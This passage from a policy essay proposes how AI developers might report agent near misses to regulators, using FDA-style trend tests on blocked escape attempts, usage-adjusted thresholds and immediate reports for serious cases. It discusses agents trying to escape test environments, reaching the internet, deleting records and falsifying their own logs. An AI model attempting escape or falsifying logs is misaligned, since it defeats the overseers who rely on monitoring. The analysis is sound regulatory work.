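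However, the test often misses moderate increases. If the true average rose from 20 to 30, the count would reach 32 in only about 38% of quarters, compared with about 91% if the average doubled to 40. A lower limit would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

A count of 32 is unusual only if people use the agent as much as before. The expected count rises and falls with use, and so does the limit:

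| Tasks in the quarter | Expected blocked attempts | Count that prompts a report |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 million | 20 | 32 |
| 2 million | 40 | 56 |

Suppose there were 20 blocked attempts in one million tasks last quarter. If use doubles this quarter, 32 attempts are fewer than expected, because the rate has fallen to 16 per million tasks. If use halves, 19 attempts should prompt a report even though the count has fallen, because the rate has risen to 38 per million.

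Device researchers often lack the figures to make this correction. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience Database* counted 1,016 adverse events involving a magnetic spinal rod for children, but the manufacturer didn't say how many children had one. The researchers estimated 6,000, which would mean about one event for every six children. AI developers can measure use much more easily, except for open-weight models.

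The developer still has to choose what to divide by. An agent that works for ten hours has more chances to misbehave than one that works for ten seconds, so hours or actions may be a better measure than tasks. A developer could also lower its rate by adding many trivial tasks, unless the law required separate rates for different kinds of work. If one agent tries the same blocked connection 15 times, those attempts aren't independent, so it would be better to count the tasks with at least one attempt and report the number of attempts separately.

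### How a new model resets the baseline

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the normal average well. A new model has no record, and its predecessor's average may not apply to it. Suppose the model has 20 blocked attempts in its first quarter and 32 in its second. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the second quarter would have at least 32 of the 52 attempts about 6% of the time. A count of 32 is therefore much weaker evidence of a change than it was with a long record.

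Waiting two years, as the FDA does, would exclude nearly every AI model, because developers replace them within months. But if each model started with a fresh baseline, agents could get worse with every release without triggering a report. For example, three successive models might have 20, 30 and 45 blocked attempts per million tasks, with each model's rate steady from quarter to quarter. The law should therefore require developers to compare each new model with the previous one as well as with its own record. It could also require separate reports during a new model's first two quarters. Developers should also say whether they changed the monitor, since a better one will catch more attempts.

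### What AI rules already require

SB 53 has required summaries since January 2026, but they don't contain this kind of count. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

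A risk assessment is a judgment, so a developer could tell the state that it considers the risk of losing control of its agents low without reporting how often the agents tried to escape. The provision also doesn't require every company to report the same figures, so officials can't easily compare companies or look for trends.

It is also hard to tell whether companies have complied. In early 2026, the state had no official reporting system and only gave companies a contact. It now has an online portal, but its page doesn't give the number of filings. A developer that followed the default schedule should have sent about three summaries by the end of November. *SB 53* makes these summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The law expressly lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but the provision quoted by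 CounselStack doesn't mention the risk summaries.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the California Legislature. The first report may contain very little because so few events qualify. If it describes only one incident, readers could probably guess the company.

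The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail. When a company that has signed the Code's safety chapter releases a model covered by the Code, it gives the AI Office a report describing the model, the risks it assessed, its safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines its reasoning. But the Code doesn't require a standard count of near misses. Companies have to publish only a summary of a report, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders can't easily check these filings either.

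### What summaries do well and badly

Summaries are better than single reports for measuring how often something happens, because they can give the number of events alongside the amount of use. They also save an agency much reading. If ten developers each sent one summary a quarter, it would receive 40 a year. The FDA considers its quarterly summaries as effective as separate reports for monitoring the devices they cover, though this is the agency's own assessment, made after a pilot study.

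The worst weakness of periodic summaries is that they are slow. On the FDA's schedule, a company that discovers a malfunction on January 1 can wait almost four months to report it. In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet. A summary for that quarter would have been due on July 31, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach began.

Trend tests also work badly for rare events. Suppose a developer expects one theft of model weights every ten years. The chance of at least one theft in a given quarter is about 2.5%, which is above the 1% limit. A trend rule would not require a report until two thefts had happened in the same quarter, even though one should be enough to require it.

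Totals can also leave out important details. A count of 20 blocked attempts would look normal even if 19 failed at the first barrier and one got past two barriers before a third stopped it. A law could reduce this problem by requiring each summary to describe the most serious case in every category.

### Immediate reports for the worst cases

A law can combine the two forms, as the FDA does. The illustrative division below uses the earlier example of an agent in a test environment and doesn't come from any law or proposal.

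| Stage | How the developer would report it |
|---|---|
| (a) A wrong setting opens the network | In the quarterly summary, unless the opening is severe and still there after a set deadline |
| (b) Agent tries to get out, monitor stops it | In the quarterly summary, unless the method is new or the rate has passed its limit |
| (c) Agent enters an outside company's system, changes nothing | Separately and at once |
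| (d) Agent deletes customer records | Separately and at once |

Developers would also have to immediately report the theft of model weights or an agent's falsification of its own logs, even if nobody had been hurt. They would report blocked attempts individually instead of in summaries if the agency asked, or while they were still fixing a serious weakness that made the attempts possible.

In the earlier example with 100,000 unusual events a year, a narrow trigger produced about 140 reports, 40 of them about precursors. Adding 40 quarterly summaries would bring the total to about 180 documents, well within the agency's capacity of 500 reports. The broad trigger would have produced more than 5,000. With the summaries, however, the other 50 precursors that the broad trigger covered might appear only as part of a count.

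A developer could also put a serious event in the summary to avoid attention. Under European device law, a manufacturer that considers a reported incident not serious has to explain why, and the authority can reject the explanation and demand a full report. An AI agency would need a similar power, and developers would have to keep the underlying record of every event they counted.

Someone would also have to check the totals against those records, and California may soon have people who could do it. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom recently signed laws that set up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. In November his expert panel recommended compulsory independent verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. An auditor could pick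 one quarter, recount the blocked attempts from the developer's logs, and compare the count and the amount of use with what the developer reported.
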